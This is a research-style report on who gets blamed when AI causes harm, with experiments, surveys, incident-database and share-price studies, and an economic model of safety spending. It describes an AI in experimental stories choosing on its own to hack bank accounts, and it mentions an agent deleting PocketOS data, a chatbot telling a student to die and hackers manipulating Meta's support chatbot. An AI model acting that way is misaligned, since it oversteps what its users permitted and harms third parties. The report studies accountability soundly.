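Carro and Lagnado asked nearly 700 people in the UK and the US to read short stories about a bank hack. In the basic version, a man asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself that the best way is to break into hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

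| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| User asks for money; AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| User tells the AI to hack; developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money; developer skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
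| User tells the AI to hack; AI described as two parts | 93 | Language model 48, acting tool 50 | not in the story |
| User asks for money; AI described as two parts | 28 | Language model 70, acting tool 79 | not in the story |

The AI's autonomy made the largest difference. When Brown ordered the hack, people blamed him far more than the AI, although the AI did the hacking. When the AI chose the method, people blamed it more than Brown. Letting the AI also choose the goal made no further difference, so people seem to care much more about who decided to break the law than about who set the goal of getting rich. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as a mechanism for carrying out the user's choice, and an AI that chooses its own method as a cause in its own right.

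People still hold humans to a higher standard. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked Brown for money and he decided to hack the bank, Brown scored 94 and the AI scored 26. The AI had scored 74 when it made the same decision.

The PocketOS deletion resembles the story in which the AI picks the method, so based on the ratings, people would be expected to blame the agent more than the customer. Most of the headlines fit that pattern, but the programmers' reaction did not.

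### A negligent developer and a divided AI

When the developer had skipped safety tests, it received the highest blame rating, above the AI that broke into the bank. The developer's presence cut the user's rating from 50 to 36, even though the researchers had made the user look worse by adding that he left the AI alone to go grocery shopping. The AI's rating moved from 74 to 68, a change small enough to be chance. When the user had ordered the hack, the developer's presence made no difference to his rating.

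The drop from 50 to 36 is only just statistically significant, and it compares separate groups of people, whose average ages were 38 and 46. But the later group wasn't more lenient in general, because it judged a user who ordered the hack as harshly as the earlier group did.

Participants gave almost equal blame to the developer that skipped its tests (82) and the one that ran them, learned that its AI could help attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors (78). By the usual standard, the developer that knew should get more blame, and participants did think it was better able to foresee the harm. One explanation is that its scenario also included a criminal, who may have drawn some of their attention. Companies are unlikely to see this result as a reason to test.

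In the last experiment, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The tool got more blame than the model (79 against 70), but the difference is statistically weak and disappeared when the user had ordered the hack. The user's rating fell from 50 to 28 when the story offered more candidates for blame, even though participants were not told to divide a fixed amount of it.

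Participants rated pieces of software, not companies, and the story mentioned ChatGPT only as an example of a language model, whereas Claude is a brand that many readers recognise. This result therefore may not mean that people would blame Cursor's maker more than Anthropic.

### Developers and deployers as separate parties

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) comes closest to testing how people assign blame across the supply chain. In three experiments with 1,153 participants, the researchers asked about the AI, its developer and its "user". Their "user" was an organisation that applied the AI to other people, which this report calls the deployer.

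In the first experiment, 209 people read that an AI system at a technology firm had rejected a job applicant called Taylor. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, said that she lacked experience, or said that it rejected her because she was a woman. In the second, 406 people read that a hospital's AI had classed Taylor as non-urgent although she had symptoms of a heart attack, again with one of three kinds of explanation. After eight hours, she saw a doctor and got medication in some versions and died in others.

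An explanation alone did not shift blame from the AI to people, as some scholars had hoped, but a sexist explanation did raise the blame on the developer and the deployer. In the hospital story, the sexist explanation affected the developer's blame more than the patient's death did, while the death had the larger effect on the hospital's blame. Lima and colleagues think this is because a developer controls how the system reaches its decisions, while a hospital controls whether to use it on patients. The effects were modest. For each party, the stronger factor accounted for about 6 or 7% of the variation in blame that the rest of the design did not explain, and the weaker factor for about 2%.

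Participants in the study also rated, from 0 to 6, how far each party had a duty to make sure the decision was correct. The hiring firm (4.0) and the developer (4.1) scored almost the same. The hospital (4.7) scored slightly higher than the developer (4.4), perhaps because people expect a hospital to look after patients whatever software it has bought. The AI scored 2.7 in the hiring case and 3.3 in the hospital case.

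Neither the sexist reason nor the death had much effect on how much participants blamed the AI. Their blame depended on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who thought it did blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the companies, and those who explained their rating by mentioning the people behind the AI blamed it less. In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed, but participants did not notice the difference. Carro and Lagnado had more success, probably because their AI decided to rob a bank, which made its autonomy easier to notice.

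These results suggest that people can blame a developer and a deployer heavily at the same time. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* summarizes a separate 2023 study by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, which found that people also held both responsible but expected the developer to pay more. That expectation may reflect who seems able to pay as much as who seems at fault.

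### Blame on Twitter

In experiments, researchers ask participants about blame and choose which parties they judge. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* instead uses Twitter posts about AI incidents to identify whom people blamed and why. As in the experiments, people often held the AI accountable for bad outcomes, while they judged humans by their intentions.

The posts also blamed targets that experimenters had not offered as options. Some people blamed the data for an AI's bias, and some blamed AI for replacing human workers. Training data, like an AI, can't be sued, and blaming it leaves open whether the fault lies with whoever collected the data, trained the model on it or used the result. The study suggests that people blame AI even when no questionnaire lists it as an option, though Twitter users are not representative of the public, and people who post about an incident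 are probably angrier than those who don't.

### Whom businesses expect to blame

Companies that buy AI mostly blame its errors on someone inside the company. In July 2026, the business communications firm 8x8 surveyed more than 2,500 technology executives in five countries. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports that 52% held the chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of a company's technology, accountable for AI agents' errors. According to CIO Dive, 16% held customer service heads accountable and 6% held legal heads accountable.

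ISACA's *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* gives a more scattered picture. ISACA is a professional association for IT audit and security professionals. Startups Magazine reported that Asana, which sells work management software, surveyed employees about failed AI agents.

| Survey | Whom respondents named |
|---|---|
| 8x8, technology executives | CIO 52%, head of customer service 16%, head of legal 6% |
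| ISACA, 2026 | Board or executives 28%, CIO or chief technology officer 18%, head of information security 13%, don't know 20% |
| Asana, workers | Person using the agent 20%, IT team 18%, agent's creator 9%, nobody or don't know 39% |

The respondents in the last row are the people most likely to be using the agent, and they were about as likely to blame the user as to blame the IT department. "Agent's creator" could mean a supplier or a colleague, since many companies let employees build their own agents. Only 9% of organisations in Asana's survey reviewed the agents employees had made.

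The CIO's position is a little like one of Elish's crumple zones. Samuel Wilson, the head of 8x8, told CIO Dive that CIOs often don't choose the vendors and can't see all the AI tools their company uses. They still get the blame, which is often misplaced when judged by their knowledge and capacity. Elish was writing about operators at the controls, though, and a CIO has more power than a safety driver to demand better information. Wilson also warned that a vendor that can't show what its model is doing is asking customers "to sign away accountability". His own company is a vendor and presumably benefits when customers worry about this.

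Other surveys found no agreement on who is responsible. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers told Wharton's researchers it was unclear who should be responsible as AI systems gained autonomy. *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can’t Agree Who Is Responsible* (Pennic, 2026) describes a December survey for the software company ABBYY in which healthcare leaders were similarly divided. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) cites studies that variously pointed to the chief technology officer, the board and the vendor.

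The vendor is otherwise nearly absent from the results, but 8x8 asked who is held responsible within the organisation, so the company that supplied the AI was not really a candidate. A board that holds its CIO responsible for a failed chatbot can also sue the supplier.

### Why the answers differ

The format of a question can change the result even when opinions stay the same. For example, a person might give the negligent developer a blame rating of 82, the AI 68 and the user 36, which were the averages in the bank story. If asked to pick one party, that person would name the developer, and the AI would seem to get no blame. If asked for percentages that add up to 100, the same person would give roughly 44, 37 and 19. A ranking would put the AI second without showing whether it was a close second. The Verasight survey about platforms had the same weakness.

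The list of parties people can blame matters as much. The published answers to YouGov's poll, for instance, don't include the AI. Carro and Lagnado's first stories had no company in them, so the AI was the only party besides Brown that people could blame. When the developer was added, people blamed the user less. Among the mock jurors, taking the AI off the list shifted blame back towards users and victims. Users seem to get whatever blame people can't comfortably place elsewhere. Percentages partly force this result because they have to add up, but Carro and Lagnado used separate ratings, which don't have to.

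The wording also differed. In the basic bank story, the AI's average blame was 78 out of 100, while nearly two-thirds of the mock jurors never gave an AI any fault. The jurors had been trained on legal fault, which required that an act show a lack of reasonable care, that the harm depend on the act, and that somebody be able to foresee the harm. A person can consistently feel that a machine is to blame while doubting that it can be careless. The stories differed too, since the bank's AI "took the initiative" and committed a crime, while the diet chatbot had told people with kidney problems to see a doctor.

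PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* describes a study in which managers caught fewer mistakes in documents when the AI that wrote them had a job title. They were also 44% more likely to pass the work on for someone else to review. One participant described colleagues who blamed errors on an AI called Kevin. A company that gives its software a human name may therefore make it easier for its staff to forget who is responsible for checking it.

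Research on self-driving cars conflicts on whether people blame an automated driver more or less than a human one, as the literature review in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes. In the study that found less blame for the automated driver, a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes. People may find it more natural to blame the human when the human has also done something wrong.

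### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies shows how much blame a model provider would get when another company's chatbot harms someone. In the stories given to mock jurors, one corporation both developed and deployed the AI. The researchers explain in a footnote that when the developer and deployer are different companies, as when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's model, they can agree by contract how to divide the risk.

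That is a fair reason to leave the question out of a study of court damages, but it doesn't apply to public blame. A contract can determine who pays the victim without affecting which company loses customers. Small companies also often can't negotiate their model provider's terms.

The other experiments each leave out a different part of the chain. Carro and Lagnado's has a developer and a user but no deployer, and the language model and the tool that takes action have no separate owners. Lima and colleagues separate the developer from the deployer, but their developer is a single party with no brand name, so the study can't separate blame for the company that trained the model from blame for the one that built the app.

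Consumer research on ordinary supply chains fills some of the gap. Hartmann and Moeller (2014), in *Chain liability in multitier supply chains?*, gave consumers stories about suppliers that had damaged the environment. Consumers held the buying company responsible, and the number of steps between it and the supplier made little difference. They blamed the buying company more when the damage was serious, and when it came from a decision rather than an accident.

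For AI, this predicts that the deployer will take the blame for its supplier's failures, as Air Canada and Deloitte did for their software. It fits less well with PocketOS, where the headlines named Claude, or with the Florida lawsuit, which also targeted Google. In a typical clothing scandal, the brand is famous and the factory is unknown, whereas an AI supplier is often better known than the deployer.

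An experiment could separate the two. Participants would read about the pharmacy chatbot's mistake, with some told that a well-known AI company had trained the model and others that an unknown one had. The researchers would also vary which company had known about the mistake, and ask participants how much they blamed each of the pharmacy, the start-up and the AI company. If the well-known company got more blame than the unknown one whatever it knew, that would be good evidence of misplaced blame.

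## What blame costs a company: responses, filings and share prices

Blame gives a company a reason to change only if it brings some loss, such as a lawsuit, departing customers or a lower share price. Participants in an experiment can blame a company without causing it any such loss. In the six episodes, the loss ranged from C$812.02 for Air Canada to billions of dollars for Facebook. Six well-known cases can't show what usually happens, but databases covering thousands of incidents give a better idea.

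### Official answers are rare

In 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging some reports as responses, meant to be official public statements by whoever developed or deployed the AI. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, about only 48 incidents. By July 2026, the database had reached incident number 1,618.

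Even that number overstates how often companies volunteer a response. The researchers found only five official statements in the 163 reports that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest were comments that companies gave when journalists or regulators asked, or reactions from others, such as victims and lawmakers. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Another was Google's admission that its Gemini model had generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Both companies promised to improve, but neither explained what it had learned.

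Companies that commented only when asked often blamed somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running articles by invented authors, its publisher blamed the outside firm that had supplied the articles. Epic Systems' sepsis prediction software made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, and the company said its customers could have adjusted it. That defense is stronger against a hospital's complaint than a patient's, but Epic was still better placed to measure the software's errors.

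Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not make accountability more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the AI in almost 45% of all the incidents in the database, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response.

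This is only partly right. An unknown developer can't issue a statement, so other people responded to the anonymous incidents, and the percentages partly compare company statements with public outcry. The 33% also represents only about 16 incidents, against an expected 22, and chance could explain that gap. Chance is much less likely to explain the large number of reactions to anonymous incidents. People seem to campaign hardest when they have nobody to sue, and companies that everyone can identify usually make no formal statement.

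About 80% of the anonymous incidents involved deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people). One of the most fully documented cases was at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students reportedly circulated in 2023. Parents demanded that the school do more, and police investigated but recovered no images. A 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied lawmakers in Washington. New Jersey promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing such images.

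Nearly all the proposed laws on deepfakes targeted the people who make or share them. Hardly anybody asked about the social networks, although Richards and colleagues point out that anonymous accounts help hide who made a deepfake. X got much more of the blame for Grok's images, but its own chatbot had made those.

### When another company deploys the model

Richards and colleagues found no case of a large technology company responding when another business had deployed its language model. Their example is *Nothing, Forever*, an AI-generated sitcom that the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned over transphobic and homophobic dialogue. Microsoft responded when its Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's model, made things up in long conversations, but Microsoft had deployed that chatbot itself. Air Canada's and Deloitte's suppliers also had little reason to respond.

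The developer and deployer are often different organisations. They were known to be different in roughly 27% of the incidents, since both were known in 71.5% and were the same organisation in about 45%.

The response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended ordinary users, but opened an investigation within a month when one of its products harmed another organisation. These are only two incidents, years apart. Seven incidents that drew a response involved a company's own product harming its users. In three of them, legislators held the company to account, sometimes under existing trade or data laws. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature.

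The database has a serious bias because it depends on news reports. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and contributors submit only a small fraction of the stories published, almost all of them in English. A few editors have submitted hundreds of reports each. The number of reports about an incident is also a poor measure of public attention, since one contributor described stopping the search when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

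If no journalist notices an AI failure, the company receives no public blame and the failure never enters the database. The share of failures that have public consequences for a company is therefore probably lower among all AI failures than among those in the database.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the US must tell investors about their most significant risks in the Risk Factors section of their annual reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete reports can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. The reports therefore give a rough idea of which harms a company expects to pay for.

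Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, so the researchers could see whether it had warned of that type of harm.

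| When the company disclosed that type of harm | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) | Google's Gemini told a student to die |
| Only after | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posted a baffling image on its own |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems kept collecting data from under-18s |
| Never | 950 (50.0%) | A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital |

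Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which the AI breaks down, gives false information or is hacked, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for instance, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not list that type of risk before or after the changes.

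Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. The owner of a defective car can sue, but the public generally can't sue over being worse informed. This explanation fits the two extremes, but people can also sue over discrimination and breaches of privacy, and companies disclosed those risks in fewer than half of cases.

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). When they had already listed the type of harm as a risk, 88% of the time they kept the same wording or made changes that added nothing about that risk. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta then added AI agents to its list of security risks without acknowledging that such an attack had already happened. After Cambridge Analytica, the SEC penalised Facebook for similar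 wording about data misuse, though Allmendinger and colleagues do not claim that Meta broke the law this time.

Companies have disclosed much more about AI risks since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Blame for their own incidents does not seem to be the main reason. Of the 972 times a company began to list a new type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

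The matching also used a loose standard that favored companies, counting Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as a warning about Bing's chatbot making things up. But a missing warning doesn't prove that the harm cost the company nothing. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and an accident that would ruin a start-up may be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors.

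Some companies changed their products after an incident. The self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the filings.

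### Sellers, users and suppliers of AI

Allmendinger and colleagues call a company a "provider" if it sells an AI system under its own name. In the pharmacy example, the provider would be the start-up, and the company that trained the model would be an upstream provider. Companies had already disclosed the type of harm in 58% of incidents where they were only the provider, 38% where they were both provider and deployer, and 24% where they were only the deployer.

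This suggests that companies selling AI expect accidents to cost them more than companies using it do, the opposite of what happened with Air Canada and Deloitte. But the companies compared differ in more than their role. Tesla had disclosed the type of harm involved in 93% of its incidents, and its crashes presumably raise the figure for providers, because the researchers did not count private drivers as deployers. Amazon had done so for only 8 of its 150 incidents. Deployers may also rely on general warnings about faulty products, without mentioning AI.

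Companies that supply models for other companies' products hardly appear in the study. When Allmendinger and colleagues also counted upstream providers, they could add only 53 incidents to the 1,901. One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and did not file these reports, even though OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Another is that news reports often leave out the supplier's name.

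### What happens to share prices

Economists usually measure the cost of bad news with an event study, which compares a company's shares with similar ones to help exclude losses unrelated to the news. If the company's shares fall 5% on a day when similar shares fall 1%, the remaining four percentage points are the "abnormal" loss. Adding up these losses over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

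Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, examined five US financial firms and found an average short-term abnormal loss of 21.04%. That would be a severe penalty, but with only five firms, one could account for most of the average. If one firm lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average would be 21%.

The study also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and less cash coming in than firms without them. The incidents may have caused this, but struggling firms may also be more likely to have incidents, for instance because they spend less on checking their software.

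Durongkadej and colleagues also measured spillover, meaning losses at other companies in the same industry. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. In an industry worth $1 trillion, that would be $1.3 billion, possibly more than the company at fault lost. But bank shares often move by several times 0.13% on an ordinary day, so five incidents are far too few to rule out chance. The figure also may not reflect losses at rivals. If the industry average includes the firm that had the incident, a firm making up 0.6% of the industry and losing 21% would lower the average by 0.13% on its own.

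Spillover can also distort estimates of the company's own loss. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, warns that news about one AI company can move the index that researchers compare it with. Suppose an accident at one chatbot company cuts its share price by 10% and its rivals' by 4% because investors expect new regulation. An event study that uses the rivals as its benchmark would put the loss at 6%. If the rivals' shares instead rose 4% because customers switched to them, the same study would put the loss at 14%.

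Allmendinger and colleagues summarise a study by Jiang, Neyland and colleagues, which found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the AI risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance. Company size may also explain the result, because most incidents whose type of harm had been disclosed involved a few very large companies, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and a single accident barely affects their profits. If disclosure itself reduces the fall in share price, companies have a reason to publish long, vague lists of possible AI harms.

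None of these studies compares the loss to a supplier with the loss to the deployer of its AI, and OpenAI had no listed shares to study.

### How large the penalty is

When a large company with many products is blamed for harm, the evidence suggests that its share price falls by a few per cent for some weeks, or often doesn't visibly fall. Facebook's shares recovered within two months in 2018, and Meta's rose on the day of the $25 billion ruling in New Mexico, perhaps because investors had feared worse. Courts and regulators impose the larger cost, usually years later.

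A small company that depends on one product can lose much more. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy within months of the scandal. The 21% average for financial firms is too uncertain to use as a typical figure, but it is consistent with some companies being badly hurt.

Deployers face more ordinary consequences, such as refunds, lost contracts and staff who have to leave. Deloitte repaid about 22% of its fee, a small sum for a firm of its size, and doubts among government buyers may have cost it more. Platforms seem to lose little when outsiders misuse them. In 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, many of them on services like Facebook, companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk. US law also largely protects platforms from liability for what others post.

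Nobody has measured the penalty for a model provider when another company's product fails. It could be close to zero when the press does not name the provider, as in the Air Canada case, or substantial when victims sue the provider directly, as they did Google, though that settlement was confidential. The evidence for a penalty on innocent rivals is even weaker, since it rests on the 0.13% figure from five financial firms.

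## How misplaced blame changes what each company spends on safety

Even a heavy penalty does little for safety if it falls on a company that could not have prevented the accident, while the one that could have prevented it pays nothing. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what this can cost.

### An incident that costs 100

Suppose that only the model provider and the start-up that built the app can do anything about the pharmacy chatbot's mistakes. A seriously wrong answer would cost £100,000, and the chatbot has a 40% chance of giving one in the coming year, so the expected harm is £40,000.

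Each company can take one precaution at a cost of 5. The provider can train its model to refer questions about combining drugs to a pharmacist, which cuts the probability of harm by 0.2 and avoids 20 of expected harm. The start-up can check answers against its medicines database, which cuts the probability by 0.1 and avoids 10. Both precautions are therefore worth more than they cost.

But a company that thinks only of its own money compares the 5 it would spend with its own share of the saving. Suppose the companies together lose as much from blame as the incident costs, so that a company with 30% of the blame loses 30. The provider's share of the 20 saved is more than 5 only if it bears over 25% of the blame. The start-up's share of the 10 saved is more than 5 only if it bears over 50%.

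| Who gets the blame | Who acts | Probability | Precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 40%, start-up 60% | Both | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Provider 100% | Provider | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Start-up 100% | Start-up | 0.3 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Provider 20%, start-up 20%, user or "the AI" 60% | Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Blaming only the provider wastes 5, compared with 15 for blaming only the start-up, because the provider's precaution is more effective. Blaming mostly the user or the software doubles the total cost.

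The two thresholds add up to 75%. If 25% or more of the blame leaks to users, victims and "the AI" combined, at least one company will do nothing, however the public divides the rest. Mock jurors gave two of the victims in the stories they judged well over 25%.

The most doubtful assumption is that blame costs the companies the full 100, since large companies often seem to lose much less. If the total penalty were 20, spending 5 would save the provider only 4, so it would spend nothing even if it took all the blame. Unless the penalty is above 75, no way of dividing it makes both companies act. But companies also have reasons to spend on safety that the model leaves out. For example, a chatbot with fewer wrong answers is easier to sell.

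### When the shares have to add up

The 40/60 split works only because the precautions are cheap. If each cost 7, the provider would need more than 35% of the blame to act, and the start-up more than 70%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no division of the blame would make both act, although both precautions would still be worth buying.

This is a simple case of a problem in economics about teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered a group whose members' individual efforts nobody can observe, so that pay can depend only on what they produce together. If the members share out everything they produce, no way of dividing it will make all of them work as hard as would be best for the group. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains the intuition: someone who slacks off keeps the whole benefit of doing less, but everyone shares the loss. Border,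 in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short version of the mathematics. Each member would have to bear the whole of any loss that he or she caused, but shares of a fixed total add up to only one. (That argument covers only sharing rules that change smoothly. The full theorem covers the others too.)

The same applies to a company that can spend a little more or a little less on safety. It should keep spending until the next £1 prevents only £1 of harm. If it bears 40% of the blame, it stops when the next £1 would prevent £2.50 of harm, because its share of that harm is £1.

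Holmstrom's solution is to stop dividing a fixed total. Suppose each company lost the full 100 after an incident, with a regulator collecting whatever was not owed to the victim. The provider would then save 20 by acting and the start-up 10, so both would act even at a cost of 7. Public blame can work this way, because people can blame two companies heavily at once. It is therefore not necessarily unjust for two companies to each take most of the blame for the same accident, provided that each could have prevented it. The drawback is that together they would expect to lose 20 when the expected harm is 10, and some companies would rather give up the business.

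Rasmusen gets around the theorem in another way, by relying on people's dislike of large, uncertain losses. In a "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen member pays when the team falls short, and the rest benefit. In a "massacre" contract, everyone pays except one randomly chosen member. The massacre works in more circumstances because it is riskier. Rasmusen opens with Mark Twain's explanation that French railways had a good safety record because somebody "has to hang for it" after an accident.

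The prospect of being the scapegoat might make every company careful, which is perhaps the best defence of a press that blames only one. But an AI company can take every sensible precaution and still have an accident, whereas in Rasmusen's model a team falls short only if somebody slacked, so a careful team is never punished. The press also tends to choose a name that readers recognise instead of choosing at random, so an obscure supplier can expect to escape blame.

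### Leaving instead of fixing

A company can also avoid blame by ending the business that attracts it. Suppose the provider earns a profit of 15 a year from the start-up before safety spending. If the provider bears 40% of the blame and both companies take precautions, it pays 5 for its own and expects to lose 4 through blame, so it keeps the customer. If the provider bears all the blame, the start-up takes no precautions, and the provider pays 5 and expects to lose another 20, so it would do better to cut off the start-up's access.

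This may be the right result if the chatbot does more harm than good. But the total cost would have been only 20 with both precautions in place, so people lose something useful if the chatbot is worth more than that to everyone involved. Small customers would probably lose access first, because they bring in the least profit and can cause equally bad headlines.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about platforms. In its model, a platform connects users with other firms, some of them harmful, and can look for the harmful ones and block them. If the platform has to pay for all the harm that those firms can't pay for, it may look too hard, because it ignores some of the profits that blocked firms lose. If the awards against it are large enough, it closes.

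The clearest case is Facebook, whose data restrictions after Cambridge Analytica also cut off academics, calendars and ticketing services. This is only moderate evidence, because Facebook makes its money from user data and may have wanted to stop sharing it anyway.

### The supplier nobody mentions

When the start-up takes all the blame, the model provider saves 5 by skipping safety work that would have prevented 20 of harm. The same problem could arise with suppliers the press never names, such as any company that may have supplied Air Canada's chatbot.

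The PocketOS deletion is a better test because the suppliers are known, and it only partly supports the worry. The headlines named Claude or Cursor and mostly left out Railway, but Railway was the company that announced a fix. If headlines determined spending on safety, the fix should have come from Anthropic or Cursor instead.

The likely explanation is that PocketOS's founder had criticised Railway at length in a post that Railway's customers read. A company that sells to programmers loses more when programmers distrust it than when the readers of a local television station's website do. Most model providers' business customers also know whose model they are using, even when the public does not. Being unknown to the press therefore probably matters less for suppliers like these than for companies that sell directly to the public.

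The evidence is thin, though. Adding a delay to an API is easier than retraining a model, so Railway might have acted first no matter who was blamed.

### Paying for a rival's accident

Blame can also fall on companies that had no part in the accident. When outsiders can't tell which companies in an industry are careful, one company's failure lowers their opinion of all of them. In 2002, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this problem a "reputation commons", in which companies share a reputation much as fishing boats share a fishery.

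Barnett and King tested this on the US chemical industry in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that hurt or killed someone, and measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations changed over the next five days. The sample covered 735 companies. The turning point was the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, which killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people.

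| Period | Average accident's effect on other companies in the same industry |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | Loss of about 0.3% |
| From Bhopal to the end of 1989 | Loss of about 1.1% |
| After the industry set up its Responsible Care programme | Almost none |

Over the 20 years, companies that had accidents lost about 1% of their share price on average. In the late 1980s, an accident at another company's plant therefore lowered a company's share price about as much as one of its own usually did. Barnett and King left Bhopal out of the calculation because it was so extreme. Their statistics explain only 1 or 2% of the movement in share prices, which is normal for this kind of study but means that a single accident's effect would be hard to notice.

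The effect on safety spending depends on whether blame spreads to other companies or moves away from the careless one. If it spreads, the careless company loses as much as before, so it has the same reason to be careful. Its rivals lose money too, but they could not have avoided that by being more careful. If the blame moves, the careless company loses less, so it has less reason to be careful. In the model, if people redirect 40% of the provider's blame to "AI companies" in general, the provider's share falls from 40% to 24%, just below the level at which it would act. Careful companies may also lose a reason to stay careful, because customers who can't recognise care won't pay extra for it. Barnett and King's figures look more like blame spreading, though they did not test the difference.

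A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to police each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the founding chairman of the US nuclear industry's own safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Chemical companies created Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster for much the same reason. Members gave plant tours, told local officials about the risks and helped each other respond to emergencies.

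Barnett and King found that the programme reduced the damage to other companies from accidents at members' plants, probably because members were more open, but it did not protect members from damage from accidents elsewhere. Earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than other companies, and critics complained that no outside body checked whether members followed the rules. An industry can apparently repair its reputation without improving its conduct much. Yue and Ingram are more optimistic in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*. They studied the New York Clearing House Association, a banking body, and argue that self-regulation can work if the industry can punish and exclude members.

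The closest AI case is the Hugging Face intrusion, after which the FTC began investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But Anthropic had had security incidents of its own, so it was not simply an innocent rival. Researchers also can't repeat the chemical study with these companies, because neither was publicly traded when the attack took place.

### Reasons not to look

People usually blame a company more if it knew about a danger, so finding out about one can be expensive. Suppose the start-up does nothing and the provider bears 30% of the blame. The provider then expects to lose 12 if it takes no precaution. A precaution costs 5 and reduces the expected loss to 6, for a total of 11, so the provider takes it.

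Now suppose that the provider has to study its model's mistakes before it can fix them, and that the study leaves documents proving it knew about them. If an accident happens anyway, its share of the blame rises to 50%. Studying and fixing the problem then costs it 5 plus an expected loss of 10, or 15 in all, compared with 12 if it never studies the problem. Any share above 35% would be enough to deter it.

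The Florida ruling on Character.AI counted Google's own research against the company, so a lawyer might well advise a client to write less down. But there is no public evidence that Google or anyone else has since done less research. Studying their models also helps companies improve them, which is worth a lot of money. OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face attack could also discourage openness, because critics took much of their case against the company from its own published account.

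A company that hides what it knows takes the risk that someone will find out. Once people learned that Facebook had kept quiet about Cambridge Analytica, its silence became one of the best reasons to blame it. Hiding is more tempting for a company whose records journalists and regulators are unlikely to see.

### Paying the other company to act

The strongest objection is that the companies can undo the effects of misplaced blame themselves by paying each other for precautions. Suppose the public blames only the provider, and the start-up's check would cost 5 and reduce the provider's expected loss by 10. The provider can pay the start-up 7 to add the check. This leaves the provider better off by 3 and the start-up by 2. The total cost falls from 25 to 20, the same as if blame had been divided well from the start. Likewise, a start-up that takes all the blame should be willing to pay the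 provider up to 20 for a precaution that costs 5.

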